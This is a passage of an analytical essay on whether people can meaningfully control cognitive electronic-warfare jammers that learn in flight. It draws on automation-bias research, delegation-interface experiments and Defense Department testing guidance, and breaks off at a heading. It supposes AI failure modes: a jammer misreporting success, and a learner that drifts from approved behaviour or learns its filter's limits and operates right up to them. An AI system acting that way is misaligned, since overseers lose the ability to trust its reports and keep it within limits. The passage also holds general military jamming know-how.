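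People control most fast machinery by stopping it and changing its instructions, not by guiding each action. When sheets come out wrong, a printing press operator stops the press, corrects the setting and restarts it. Stock exchanges suspend trading when prices fall too far, although nobody could review every trade as it happened. In the same way, an officer can halt the jamming to limit the damage, add the ambulance network to the protected emitters and let the jammer resume under the new instruction.

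A halt can also be partial. In an example from the Joint Chiefs of Staff manual, an air traffic centre asks for five minutes without jamming in a band 100 megahertz wide. The crew could continue jamming on all other frequencies.

This is a good reply as long as the officer can revise the intent in flight. If planners loaded every goal before take-off and the officer has only an on-off switch, the jammer will probably repeat the mistake as soon as it restarts. In that case, the officer can limit what the jammer does but cannot shape its choices within that limit.

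Stopping a jammer, unlike stopping a printing press, may leave the crew exposed to a missile. An officer who expects stopping the jammer to be fatal cannot realistically use the switch, however quickly it works. Being able to halt a single band or emitter is therefore more useful than having a faster master switch. The master switch is best kept for when the jammer has clearly gone wrong or no radar threatens the aircraft.

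### The pilot who is alone

The two-second figure applies to an officer whose main job is to watch the jammer. In a single-seat aircraft such as the F-35, the pilot also has to fly, navigate, talk on the radio, watch for other aircraft and use weapons. If the pilot checks the jammer's display every 30 seconds, a mistake will go unseen for 15 seconds on average. The pilot then takes two seconds to respond, and in those 17 seconds the invented jammer makes 1,700 choices. If it would otherwise have jammed the wrong radio for a minute, more than a quarter of that minute passes before the pilot intervenes.

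Asking the pilot for approval would probably make matters worse. The requests would arrive as unfamiliar radars appeared, just when the pilot may need to turn away or dive. A pilot who ignored the requests would leave the aircraft unprotected, and one who approved them without reading them would add nothing to the jammer's own decisions.

Such a pilot would also have difficulty meeting the three conditions for delegating authority. A switch within reach gives the pilot positive control of the jammer, but the pilot may have little time to follow the electromagnetic surroundings or monitor the jamming. A commander might therefore give the authority to an officer in another aircraft or on the ground. That officer would depend on a radio link, which the enemy or the jammer itself could disrupt.

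Relaying an order to stop jamming is also slow. If the affected user, the officer and the pilot each took ten seconds to pass on or carry out the order, the jamming would continue for half a minute. Sending the officer's command straight to the jammer would save the last ten seconds, but it could also remove the aircraft's protection while the pilot was relying on it. The pilot would need an immediate warning and a way to restore the jamming if a missile was coming.

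A lone pilot can more realistically choose a mode before the dangerous part of the flight, when there is still time to think. After that, the pilot may have only a single switch as a practical means of control, and preventing mistakes depends mostly on limits that apply without human supervision.

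## Whether the operator can know what the system is doing

An officer with the time and authority to stop a jammer still needs a reason to do so. Jamming is invisible, so the officer depends on the jammer's display. The software that chose the response also assesses whether it worked. Even the real-time feedback that DARPA wanted from ARC would have been an inference that an officer could easily mistake for a measurement.

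### A radar that goes quiet

Suppose a radar tracking an aircraft stops transmitting a few seconds after jamming starts. The jamming may have ruined the radar's picture and made the crew give up. The crew may instead have switched the radar off to keep it from being located and attacked, or they may be waiting for the aircraft to come closer while a second radar tracks it. The aircraft is safer if the crew gave up and in greater danger if they are waiting, but the jammer's receiver detects no signal from the radar in either case.

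Other signs are just as ambiguous.

| What the jammer's receiver picks up | If the jamming is working | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| The radar stops transmitting | The crew has given up on a useless picture | The crew is hiding, or another radar has taken over |
| The radar changes its signal | The crew is trying to escape the jamming | The radar has moved to the next stage of an attack |
| The radar carries on as before | The crew is following a false aircraft | The crew is following the real one |
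| A radio network falls silent | Messages are no longer getting through | Nobody has anything to say |

A jammer that creates a false aircraft works best when the radar's crew notices nothing wrong, so an outside observer may be unable to tell complete success from complete failure.

How strongly a sign indicates that jamming worked depends on how often it would appear if the jamming had failed. In an invented example, jamming has an even chance of working, and a radar goes quiet in 60% of successes and 30% of failures. Silence then raises the chance that the jamming worked from 50% to 67%. But if enemy radar crews learn that jammers ease off when a radar goes quiet, they may start switching off just as often when the jamming has failed. Silence would then leave the chance at 50%, but a display that treats silence as success would still report success.

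The jammer's own errors make it even harder to infer from a radar's signal whether jamming has worked. Software that mistakes an unfamiliar radar for a search radar will probably choose a response meant for search radars. If the signal then changes because the radar has begun to guide a missile, the same mistake may lead the software to conclude that a search radar has lost its target and to report that the jamming worked.

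### What an independent check would need

An independent check of the jammer's judgement requires evidence that would differ if that judgement were wrong. A second display that repeats the jammer's conclusion in another format does not provide such evidence, and neither does a second aircraft with the same software.

Better evidence would come from a different kind of observation, such as intelligence staff overhearing the radar's crew complain that they have lost the aircraft. If such a complaint is five times as likely when the jamming works as when it doesn't, hearing one after the radar has gone quiet raises the chance of success in the example from 67% to 91%. This holds only if the two signs are independent, and an enemy who suspects that someone is listening can stage a complaint too.

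The crew could also test the jamming's effect by pausing it. If the radar returns to its old behaviour whenever the jamming stops and abandons it whenever the jamming restarts, the jamming is probably the cause. But pausing the jamming removes any protection it provides, so this check suits exercises and distant radars better than a missile attack.

Designers could make the jammer's own reports easier to test by having the display show, before each new response, what change the software predicts in the emitter and how soon. The officer could then see when a prediction fails. If the software interprets the emitter's behaviour only afterwards, it can report almost any behaviour as a success.

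All these checks take time, and the best evidence may arrive after the aircraft has landed. The officer would still benefit from a display that distinguishes "the radar has stopped transmitting" from "the jamming is working", because the receiver can detect only the first.

### How people lose track of automation

An officer also has to notice and understand what the display shows. Psychologists use the term "situation awareness" for a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. People who supervise automation tend to lose some of this awareness.

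In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris published an experiment in which people did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to make recommendations. When the system failed, people with poor situation awareness took longer to make decisions themselves. How much awareness people lost depended largely on how much control they had kept while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from actively working through information to passively receiving it. The participants had no second task, so a busy pilot could well do worse.

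The broadest evidence comes from a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues. They combined 18 experiments, from fields such as aviation and process control, that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The original papers rarely reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the results and calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1.

| As automation increased | Average correlation |
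|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 |
| Performance when it failed and people took over | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | −0.24 |

The trade-off was much sharper in the six experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects actions. The correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a failure fell to −0.90. The −0.90 figure rests on little data, because only nine of the 18 experiments measured how well people took over. Cognitive jammers are well past the boundary between analysis and action selection, since they are designed to select actions. Of the 11 experiments that measured situation awareness, five found a loss with more automation, four found no effect and two found a gain.

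A common proposal is an intermediate level of automation, in which the machine does part of the work and people stay involved. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) examined a range of levels in a dynamic control task. Onnasch and colleagues found no level that was clearly best. Each step towards more automation seemed to improve routine performance but make failures harder to handle, so designers had to choose which mattered more.

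Jamieson and Skraaning, discussing the same 18 experiments, have reservations about using such data to predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system. They think complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable. Most participants in the experiments were students, which adds to the doubt, although the three experiments with experts did not show a different trade-off. Research on cars is also mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some earlier studies found drivers looked away from the road much more when automation was on, while others did not.

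These objections are good reasons not to predict how much awareness an electronic warfare officer would lose, but they do little to support assuming that the officer would lose none, especially when the jammer works well for a long time before it fails.

### Trust in a machine that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for other evidence. It can lead people to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or to act on the machine's advice when it is wrong. An officer might leave a missile warning unexamined because the jammer indicates success, or approve an attack on an allied radio network because the display labels it hostile.

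*Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises experiments for the US Air Force on people supervising simulated drones. In one experiment, participants assigned tasks to the drones and then chose new routes for them. The researchers varied how much of each job the software did and how reliable the routing software was. Participants with more automation became complacent, and some missed a routing error that came after a run of correct routes. Those who did more of the routing themselves were less affected by the software's reliability.

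In an earlier experiment in the series, by contrast, participants took longer over routing when automation was high, because they were checking the work of software they knew to be imperfect. An officer who distrusts a jammer may spend so long checking it that its speed is no longer an advantage.

People also lost track of what they had delegated. In the Air Force experiments, they did better when the two linked jobs had similar levels of automation than when one job was highly automated and the other was not. Ruff and Calhoun attribute this to mode errors, in which people act on a false belief about how the automation is set. A jammer that waits for approval against radios but acts at once against radars could cause the same confusion. Varying the permissions to protect neutral users may therefore make the officer's job harder.

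In another experiment, operators managing four simulated drones did best on several measures under on-the-loop supervision, in which the system acted unless they objected. But the drones also destroyed friendly targets by mistake more often under this arrangement, an error that the supervision was supposed to prevent.

From the officer's point of view, relying on the machine may be reasonable. Suppose a jammer's reports of success are right 98% of the time, and an officer who second-guesses them catches 80% of the false ones but also rejects 5% of the true ones. Out of 1,000 reports, the officer would correctly reject 16 and wrongly reject 49. If accepting a false report did as much harm as rejecting a true one, the officer would do best to accept every report.

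The two errors are seldom equally harmful, because believing a false report may get the crew killed, while rejecting a true one may only mean a second attempt. But an officer whose objections have been wrong three times out of four will find it hard to keep objecting. Independent evidence would help. If it cut wrongful rejections from 5% to 1%, the officer would reject about ten true reports while still catching the same 16 false ones, and objecting would be worthwhile even if the two errors were equally harmful.

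### Calling plays

The experiments so far mostly concern people checking a machine's work. In supervision by intent, people also direct the machine. Researchers have tested this with delegation interfaces, which let a person give a machine goals or instructions at different levels of detail. Many of these interfaces use "plays", a term from team sports, where a coach names a plan the team has already learned and the players work out the details.

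An Air Force control station called IMPACT shows how this works with robots. The operator chooses a type of play, such as air surveillance, and a building to watch. The software recommends a vehicle and plans a route that avoids no-fly zones. For more control, the operator can choose the vehicle or steer it by hand. In *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)*, Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017) report that one person could effectively manage a dozen simulated vehicles this way while defending a base.

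Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation*, argue that people can rarely work with automation as flexibly as they delegate to each other. They expect more flexible automation to improve situation awareness and overall performance, balance workload better and help people judge when to rely on the machine. If they are right, people who direct a machine will keep much of the awareness they would lose by only watching it.

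They and their colleagues had already tested part of this idea with RoboFlag, a simulated game in which two teams of robots try to capture each other's flag. *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) describes three experiments in which people supervised up to eight robots by calling plays, setting points for the robots to travel through, or both.

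In the first experiment, the delegation interface raised the success rate and shortened missions when people couldn't predict whether the opposing team would attack or defend. In the second, people did best when they could switch between plays and manual control, although they reported a slightly higher workload. The third compared eight interfaces, which differed in how abstract the commands were and whether a play could apply to several robots at once. Flexible interfaces gave better results with four robots, but the advantage disappeared with eight.

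The result with eight robots matters for jammers meant to work in networks or against several radars at once. Flexibility may help an officer who is dealing with one radar but become a burden when there are many. The number eight has no special meaning for jamming, because a radar may demand more or less attention than a robot in a game of capture the flag.

Other results are mixed on whether one person can supervise several vehicles. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) describes a DARPA exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021 in which a single commander directed a swarm of ground and air robots. According to IEEE Spectrum, the swarm had more than 100 vehicles and the commanders felt overwhelmed only for brief periods. But the data came from two commanders, both members of the team that ran the swarm. In *Effectiveness of Human-Autonomy Teams in UAV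 Operations*, McGuire and Monarrez (2021) found that five of six operators violated airspace limits when they managed more than one ScanEagle, a small reconnaissance drone. Both samples are tiny, and training, equipment and the task could all explain the difference.

The Air Force also had 19 drone operators try or review a design that let them move between manual flying and spoken plays. Ruff and Calhoun report that the operators' ratings and comments were favourable, particularly about taking control and handing it back. This is useful evidence about whether operators would accept such a design, but the sessions did not test whether they would notice that an automated play had gone wrong.

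Another of the Air Force experiments compared software that adjusted its own level of automation with a version that let people choose the level. People who chose were slightly better at noticing changes elsewhere on the display but took slightly longer over the main task. Personality strongly affected their choices. Highly extraverted participants tended to let the software act unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted ones preferred to give consent first. Two officers with identical orders might therefore leave the same jammer in different modes unless a commander sets the mode for them.

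### Changing the goals during a mission

A play still tells the machine what kind of thing to do. *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (Clare, Cummings and colleagues, 2012) tested something closer to supervision by intent, in which people changed the planning software's priorities during the mission. Thirty people each supervised four simulated vehicles, three that searched for targets and one that carried weapons. The software proposed schedules by weighing five aims: covering ground, completing search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile ones and saving fuel.

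One group used weights fixed by the designers. A second group could choose one aim at a time as the most important. A third could tick any combination of aims, which the software then treated as equally important. Everyone completed two 20-minute missions, and the orders changed every five minutes in one of them.

| | Fixed weights | One aim at a time | Any combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall mission results | Similar | Similar | Similar |
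| Average changes of priority per mission | None possible | 28.3 | 12.4 |
| People who destroyed a target against orders | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| How people rated their own performance and confidence | Lower | Lower | Highest |

The third group answered questions about the mission more accurately than the second, and was better than the fixed-weight group at updating target labels when new intelligence arrived. Clare and colleagues suggest that managing the goals kept the third group more involved, as one would expect from Miller and Parasuraman's argument. The extra control did not noticeably increase their workload.

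The second group was the fastest to find targets when the orders made that the top priority, presumably because the software was optimizing for a single aim. But all three people who broke the rules of engagement were in this group. Each destroyed a hostile target while the orders forbade it, although a person had to approve every weapon launch. Clare and colleagues could not tell whether inexperience, poor training or the design was to blame. With three cases in a group of about ten, the result could also be due to chance. Still, it is a reason to be wary of interfaces that let an officer express only one priority, because the officer must then remember all the others.

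Confidence was a poor guide to success. The third group rated its own performance highest even though its mission results were no better than anyone else's. Clare and colleagues describe a similar result in an earlier planning experiment with six people. The best plans, judged by target value and time taken, came from the version in which people could not change the weights, yet participants preferred the version that gave them most control and trusted its plans more. They had also considered risk and distance, which the scoring left out, so their plans may have been worse, or may have been better by those standards.

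### What changes when nobody can see the result

None of these experiments involved jamming, and the results that apply to it best are about the officer rather than the machine. People who choose goals seem to stay better informed than people who only watch, and they can make those choices at a manageable pace. In the experiment by Clare and colleagues, the second group changed priorities about once every 42 seconds and the third about once every 97. Both groups made changes far less often than a jammer makes individual choices, but often enough to respond when an attack turns into a rescue.

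The mission results carry over less well to jamming. Clare and colleagues assumed perfect sensors, so the software never missed a target within range or reported one that wasn't there. When a participant asked for more tracking and the display showed more targets tracked, the increase was real. A jammer's officer would see only what the software had inferred. Someone who raises the priority of protection and then sees a higher protection score has learned that the software registered the order, but may have learned little about whether the aircraft is safer.

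Good delegation might make this problem worse. If setting goals increases confidence without improving results, as it did in the third group, an officer may become more willing to accept the jammer's reports. An overconfident drone operator will eventually see a vehicle in the wrong place, but the officer may notice nothing unusual until a missile arrives, or may never learn that the jamming cut off an ambulance crew's radio.

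A direct test would require officers to supervise a jammer that sometimes falsely reported success, and experimenters to know the true state of the radar. The experimenters could then compare how often officers noticed the false reports when they had chosen the goals, approved each response or only watched. Adding a display of independent evidence would show whether officers can use it under pressure.

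### Posey's case for trust through use

Some operators hesitate to endorse cognitive electronic warfare because they fear life-threatening failures like the crashes of self-driving cars. Posey, a US Navy commander who teaches at the US Army War College, argues in *Speak Over the Noise* (2023) that these operators must learn to trust the systems. His article is an opinion piece without data.

He expects a war against a capable enemy to fill the spectrum with radars, radios and jammers from both sides, in weather and terrain that affect how signals travel. The enemy may also have undiscovered jammers. He writes that the result will be "far too complex for a human to make sense of during a mission", so machines must find free frequencies and predict where jamming will occur. A military without them risks being slower than its enemy.

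If Posey is right, critics should compare cognitive systems with an unaided officer, not with one who understands everything. The unaided officer would also act on guesses, and probably worse ones. A jammer whose estimate of its own success is sometimes wrong could still leave the crew safer and better informed than a receiver that picks up more signals than they have time to interpret.

But complexity also makes the machine harder to check. Posey's main examples are about keeping friendly communications working, where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. An officer who could never pick a free frequency out of thousands can still tell whether a message got through on the one the machine chose. After a jammer attacks a radar, the officer usually has no comparable way to check the result, so there is a stronger case for trusting a machine to manage friendly radios than to jam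 hostile radars.

Posey acknowledges that artificial intelligence fails unexpectedly and can make people too reliant on it. He treats this as a reason to adopt it sooner, so that the people who will use it in combat can help engineers find and fix its flaws. He expects the work to take computer scientists, tactical experts and intelligence analysts years together at test ranges and in simulations.

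This plan is sensible when users can find out that the machine was wrong. At a test range, the people operating the radar can report afterwards whether they lost the aircraft. After 100 runs, an officer might know that the jammer's reports of success were correct 90 percent of the time, but only 60 percent when the radar was unfamiliar, and would have grounds to trust it less against unfamiliar radars. In combat, the same officer might see 100 reports of success and hear nothing from the enemy. The officer would grow more comfortable with each flight whether or not the reports were true, which is how complacency developed in the Air Force experiments.

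Posey writes that the Defense Department will have to enter many signals by hand because its ranges cannot yet reproduce them. A jammer's track record on a range is therefore least informative about the emitters that made cognitive jammers necessary, so commanders could treat its reports about new types of radar as provisional.

Training could also prepare officers for false reports. In some exercises, the display could report success while the radar's crew continued to track the aircraft, so that officers would learn what such a failure looks like before one could kill them. The IEEE AESS lecture on training suggests using cognitive systems as teachers, because human experts are scarce and software is easy to copy. That could give many more officers practice, but the training system would need a source of truth other than the jammer's own software, or officers would learn to accept the jammer's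 mistakes.

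## Whether a system that learns in flight stays within what was approved

A jammer that learns in flight may behave differently a month after an officer trained with it on a test range, even if the officer, the orders and the aircraft are the same. The people who approved it for combat have the same problem, because the version they tested is no longer the one in use. How far the jammer can depart from what they approved depends on which parts of its behaviour the software is allowed to change.

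### Four designs

A jammer that only looks up responses in a fixed threat library is the most predictable kind. If it matches a signal to the wrong entry, it will do so every time, so testers who find the mistake can correct it.

A jammer that chooses among tested responses is less predictable, because its choice can depend on the situation as well as the signal, but people still know everything it might transmit. If it has 50 responses and may meet 200 known emitters, a simulator can run all 10,000 pairs.

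The number of combinations to test grows quickly once the software may adjust a tested response's settings. Six settings with 20 possible values each give 64 million combinations. Testers can try the extremes and a sample of the rest, which works well if a small change in a setting always causes a small change in effect. In *T&E of Cognitive EW*, a briefing from the Institute for Defense Analyses, Tate (2020) warns that testers cannot assume this everywhere.

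Learning adds a different difficulty because results change the software's later choices. The jammer can respond to the same signal one way on Monday and another on Friday, depending on what it encountered in between. Over 20 encounters, each with one of five types of emitter, it could face about 95 trillion different sequences (5²⁰), and each could leave it with slightly different estimates of what works.

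| Design | What people can know before take-off | What they cannot know |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lookup | Every response and the signal that triggers it | How the jammer will match a signal missing from the table |
| Choice among tested responses | Every response | Which one it will choose in a situation nobody tried |
| Adjusted settings | The types of response and the range of each setting | The exact signal, and its effect between the tested points |
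| Learning that changes later choices | The starting version, the learning rule and any fixed limits | What the jammer will prefer after an unfamiliar series of encounters |

A jammer could learn which of ten reviewed responses works best against a new radar. It would not need to invent its own signals, so people would still know every response it might use.

Designers can also restrict how much of the software changes. Haigh describes a neural network that engineers train before the mission. They then freeze all but its last layer, which the system retrains in flight. She recommends this because it makes learning fast, but it also helps testers, since the features the network picks out of a signal stay the same. But the last layer turns those features into a label such as "hostile radar", so a small change there can have a large effect.

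### Trying a response is an act against someone

A jammer has to transmit a response to find out what it does to a radar. C4ISRNET's *What is the difference between adaptive and cognitive electronic warfare* (2016) reports Werner Dahm, then chair of the US Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board, as saying that cognitive systems stimulate the enemy's system, look at what comes back and try a few waveforms until one works. That may be what DARPA meant by "system probing" in its 2015 budget entry for ARC.

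Even when the software transmits to gather data, the signal is interference to whoever receives it. It can reveal the aircraft, disrupt a neutral user, or show the enemy a response that commanders wanted to save for a more important battle. In a tense period before a war, the other side might take it for an attack.

Learning software can also improve by transmitting responses other than the one it rates highest. Suppose a jammer estimates one response's chance of success at 60% and another's at 50%, but the second would really succeed 90% of the time. If the jammer always transmits the response with the higher estimate, it never collects the data to correct its estimate of the second. Engineers therefore often have learning software choose a different response in a small share of cases. At 5%, the invented jammer that makes 100 choices a second would run five experiments a second, or 18,000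 an hour.

Commanders could cap the number of trials, confine them to certain areas or allow only responses that someone has reviewed. The software could also hold back any trial whose worst plausible effect on friendly radios exceeds a set limit. This is more flexible but works only if the software estimates its own uncertainty accurately. Commanders could also ban deliberate trials, but the jammer would then learn only from listening and from the jamming it would have done anyway, and might never find the 90% response.

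Such a ban is incomplete when the emitter is new. Nobody knows what the jammer's first response to an unfamiliar radar will do, so that response is an experiment whether or not the software labels it as one. Switching off an "exploration" setting is therefore not enough to prevent experiments on unknown emitters. Commanders who want none have to restrict the transmissions themselves, for instance by requiring an officer to approve the first one.

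### Approving the way a system learns

Engineers usually train a model on part of the data, measure its errors on the rest and put it into service if the errors are few enough. A cognitive system keeps learning in service, so they would have approved only its starting point. Haigh therefore wants testers to validate the learning process instead. GovEvents' *Assuring Cognitive EW Systems*, the abstract of one of her talks, warns that the system "may never be the same twice" and that testing must become a continuous process instead of a final exam.

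Haigh and Andrusenko list twelve learning goals to evaluate alongside other measures of performance. The questions on the right, which are not theirs, apply these goals to a jammer.

| Learning goal | A question testers might ask |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of characterisation and decisions | Does it identify radars and choose responses correctly? |
| Data requirements | How many examples does it need, and how clean? |
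| Learning rate | How much does one engagement change it? |
| Generalisability to surprise | Does it cope with a radar unlike any in its training? |
| Usability and explainability | Can the officer follow its choices? |
| Complexity of mission | Does it still learn properly among many emitters? |
| Computation for training and inference | Can the aircraft's processor keep up? |
| Robustness to data variation | Does a weak or noisy signal mislead it? |
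| Ability to determine its own confidence | Can it tell a good estimate from a guess? |
| Performance over time | Is it better or worse after 50 flights? |
| Scalability to new system capabilities | Can it learn to use a new antenna? |
| Portability to new hardware | Does it learn the same way on another computer? |

None of the twelve measures covers whether the system, as it learns, stays within the limits people have set. Haigh may include that among the other measures, but a jammer could score well on all twelve and still learn to disrupt an ambulance service.

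Engineers already approve some processes without approving every result. Shephard Media reports that Haigh criticised people who say "we will never let AI make decisions in the field", and contrasted their attitude with the Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for estimating the state of a system. In an aircraft's navigation system, the filter revises its estimates throughout the flight, and nobody approves each revision. But its rule is simple enough for engineers to calculate how large its errors should be when its assumptions hold. They can rarely do the same for a system that learns how to jam an unfamiliar radar.

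They would have to rely on trials instead. Testers might start with many identical copies of the jammer, send each through a different series of simulated encounters with learning switched on, and then give them all the same test. The results would show how much the copies had come to differ and whether any had begun to break a limit. The simulated radars would have to react to the jamming, because a recording cannot show what an enemy would have done next. Haigh calls for automated closed-loop tests of this kind.

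Such trials would probably expose a conflict between learning quickly and staying predictable. Haigh wants systems to learn from a single observation, because a rare radar mode may kill the crew before there is a second. But a jammer that learns a lot from one observation also learns a lot from one coincidence. Suppose it estimates a poor response's chance of success at 0.3 and a good one's at 0.6. It transmits the poor response, the radar happens to go quiet, and the software counts this as a success. A simple learning rule moves the estimate part of the way towards the latest result, with success counted as 1:

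new estimate = old estimate + rate × (result − old estimate)

At a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate rises from 0.3 to 0.37 and the jammer still chooses the good response. At a rate of 0.8, it rises to 0.86 and the jammer switches to the poor one. At the lower rate, the jammer would switch only after six false successes in a row, but it would also need six real successes to switch if the poor response had started to work.

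Haigh addresses scarce data by building scientific and engineering knowledge into the software, so that it does not have to learn everything from observation. That knowledge might help the software reject physically implausible results, but it would not help if the radar's crew switched the radar off, whether or not they meant to mislead the jammer.

### Small steps

Haigh also advises developers to add cognition gradually, asking separately whether a system needs to understand the signals around it better, make better decisions, or learn from its mistakes. A program that needs only the first two can leave out in-flight learning, and testers can then approve a finished product.

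At a panel covered by Naylor Network, she compared this approach to cruise control, which drivers once distrusted and now expect. She said the biggest barrier to cognitive electronic warfare is fear of doing the wrong thing, and argued that even a tiny improvement on the previous version justifies taking a risk.

Small steps do make it easier to find which change caused a problem. But learning in flight is a large step for whoever has to approve the jammer, even if it changes little of the code. The comparison with cruise control is too favorable, because a driver notices at once when the car speeds up, whereas an officer may never find out that a jammer has started to fail. Cruise control also does not rewrite its own rules while the car is moving.

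Approval could also proceed in steps. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes task-based certification, in which testers clear a system for limited tasks and add others as it matures, much as instructors do with trainees. A jammer might at first be allowed to learn only over the sea and only against radars aiming at its own aircraft.

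### How much a test can promise

Even thorough validation gives only a statistical result. If a jammer completes 300 independent test missions without breaking a limit, testers can say with 95% confidence that it would break one in no more than about 1% of similar missions. That estimate may not apply to a mission against a radar nobody has seen before, because the mission may not be similar to the tests.

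Adding test missions does not help much if they involve the same few emitters. Recent shipboard electronic warfare programs had only two validated threat models for operational tests, according to *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a fiscal 2025 report by DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office. Even if a jammer stayed within its limits against every type of emitter in its tests, and those types were a random sample of the ones it would meet in war, it could still exceed them against a large share of the rest.

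| Types of emitter tested, with no failures | Largest share of types on which it could still fail (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |

The calculation ignores what engineers know about how radars work, which should let them rule out some failures without a test. On the other hand, it assumes a random sample, while an enemy will prefer wartime waveforms that testers are least likely to have.

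The jammer may also have changed by the time it meets them. Tate points out that operational testers traditionally judge a system as it is today, but with a learning system they must also predict what it might become.

### What official testers have said

In 2016, the year BLADE flew, the Air Force was still asking whether the algorithms were mature enough. Its Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent scientists, studied how to respond to uncertain or adaptive threats in electronic warfare. Under its charter, the board was to survey the latest machine learning and decision-making algorithms and judge what performance was realistic in the near, middle and far term. C4ISRNET reports that Dahm called cognitive electronic warfare the "Holy Grail", the hardest kind to achieve, but thought simpler adaptive systems were achievable on the Air Force's timescales. Machine learning has since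 advanced so much that his assessment is mainly of historical interest.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets rules for operational tests of systems that use artificial intelligence. It mentions cognitive electronic attack as an example but excludes reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its own actions, until test procedures mature. Haigh expects cognitive jammers to learn in this way, so the manual's procedures would not cover their learning, which is the part that most needs testing.

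The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) also left a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later releases. It said that comprehensive testing was no longer feasible for many AI components. The department's September guidebook on autonomous systems estimated that such a system might meet conditions that could easily number in the billions or trillions.

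DOT&E has begun work specifically on electronic warfare. According to its *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity*, a unit that DOT&E runs with the Defense Intelligence Agency examined 38 projects in fiscal 2025 and combined 19 reports into a *Cognitive Electronic Warfare Compendium*. The subjects included learning during use and models of enemy systems that are also cognitive. The unit also delivered more than 50 detailed threat models that react to jamming, so the shortage of test emitters may be easing. DOT&E's public account does not include the compendium's conclusions.

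Continuous testing would also need more people and equipment than a single final test, and both are short. Bertuca (2025), in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*, reported that DOT&E lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise for artificial intelligence and electronic warfare. That May, the Secretary of Defense ordered the office to cut its staff, which affected oversight of 173 weapon programs, according to Legis1. In December, *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) covered an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, which found that the department's test policies did not fully follow good practice, such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly. The auditors made 13 recommendations.

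The 2024 manual does tell testers to support ways of returning a fielded system to an earlier version or a safer mode if it performs badly, which would reduce what they have to predict. A commander could go further by having every jammer return to the approved version after each flight. Analysts would then decide which of its lessons to keep, using the kind of stored data that DARPA wanted from ARC. Changes could build up for hours rather than months. Haigh argues that these systems cannot wait until after the mission to learn, but a reset on landing would still let the jammer learn during the fight. The drawback is that the next crew might meet the same radar before anyone had reviewed what the jammer learned about it.

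### A filter that does not learn

If a fixed filter, like the transmitter block described earlier, checks each signal before it reaches the antenna, people do not have to predict everything a learning system will do. Engineers call this runtime assurance, and the Department of Defense includes it among the methods for testing systems that keep learning. Testers can examine such a filter thoroughly because it is simple and does not change.

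| Limit | What the filter needs to know | Can a fixed filter enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | What the jammer is transmitting | Yes |
| Power | How strongly it is transmitting | Yes |
| Time | The time of day | Yes, with a reliable clock |
| Place | The aircraft's position | Yes, if the navigation is right |
| Jam only radars that are aiming at this aircraft | What the emitter is doing | Only as well as it can interpret the signal |
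| Spare ambulance radios | Whose emitter it is | Only as well as it can classify the emitter |

Because the filter enforces the first four limits, the objection that approval lapses once a system learns does not apply to them. Unless the hardware fails, the jammer cannot leave its permitted band, however much it has learned. The limit on place is the least certain of the four, because an enemy may jam satellite navigation. If the filter cannot tell where the aircraft is, it could block everything, which protects people on the ground but may leave the crew defenceless.

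Limits that depend on whose emitter it is cannot be this firm, because a wrong label defeats them, as in the earlier example of misidentified ambulance radios. Engineers could put a frozen classifier in the filter so that learning in flight could not make it less accurate. But learning could still change how often the filter's mistakes lead to attacks. Suppose the frozen classifier wrongly clears two of 100 ambulance radios for attack. When the jammer attacks those two and they fall silent, the learner records two successes. It may then attack them more often, and the two ambulance crews would lose more of their calls even though the filter has not changed.

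A filter also cannot ensure that the jammer carries out the officer's intent. If the jammer learns to underestimate how much a certain response protects the aircraft, it may not transmit when the officer wanted it to jam. The filter cannot correct this because it can only block signals that the jammer proposes.

The filter can even cause such an error. Tate warns that interactions between run-time monitors and a system's core functions add complexity and need their own tests. If the filter blocked a response over a city without reporting the block to the learning software, the software would detect no effect on the radar and might rate the response as useless. It could then avoid that response over the sea, where the filter would have allowed it and the crew needed it. Engineers could prevent this by having the filter report each block, but the software might then learn where the limits are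 and operate right up to them, so any safety margin would have to be built into the filter.

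## Whether control lies with planners, programmers and commanders instead

Commanders, spectrum staff, programmers and planners make many of the important decisions about a cognitive jammer before the officer in the aircraft has to act. For example, a filter in the transmitter protects a frequency because somebody, perhaps weeks earlier, decided that it should. If such decisions shape and bound the jamming, people control it even when the officer does nothing. This suggests a reply to critics who call human control nominal because the officer has only seconds to act and a display that may be misleading.

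Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition allows control to lie with planners, programmers and commanders, because a system can respond to the reasons of people who are not present. But the involvement of many people does not prove that any of them has control. For each outcome that matters, at least one of them has to be able to change it, know enough to do so, and act early enough.

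### One question, five people

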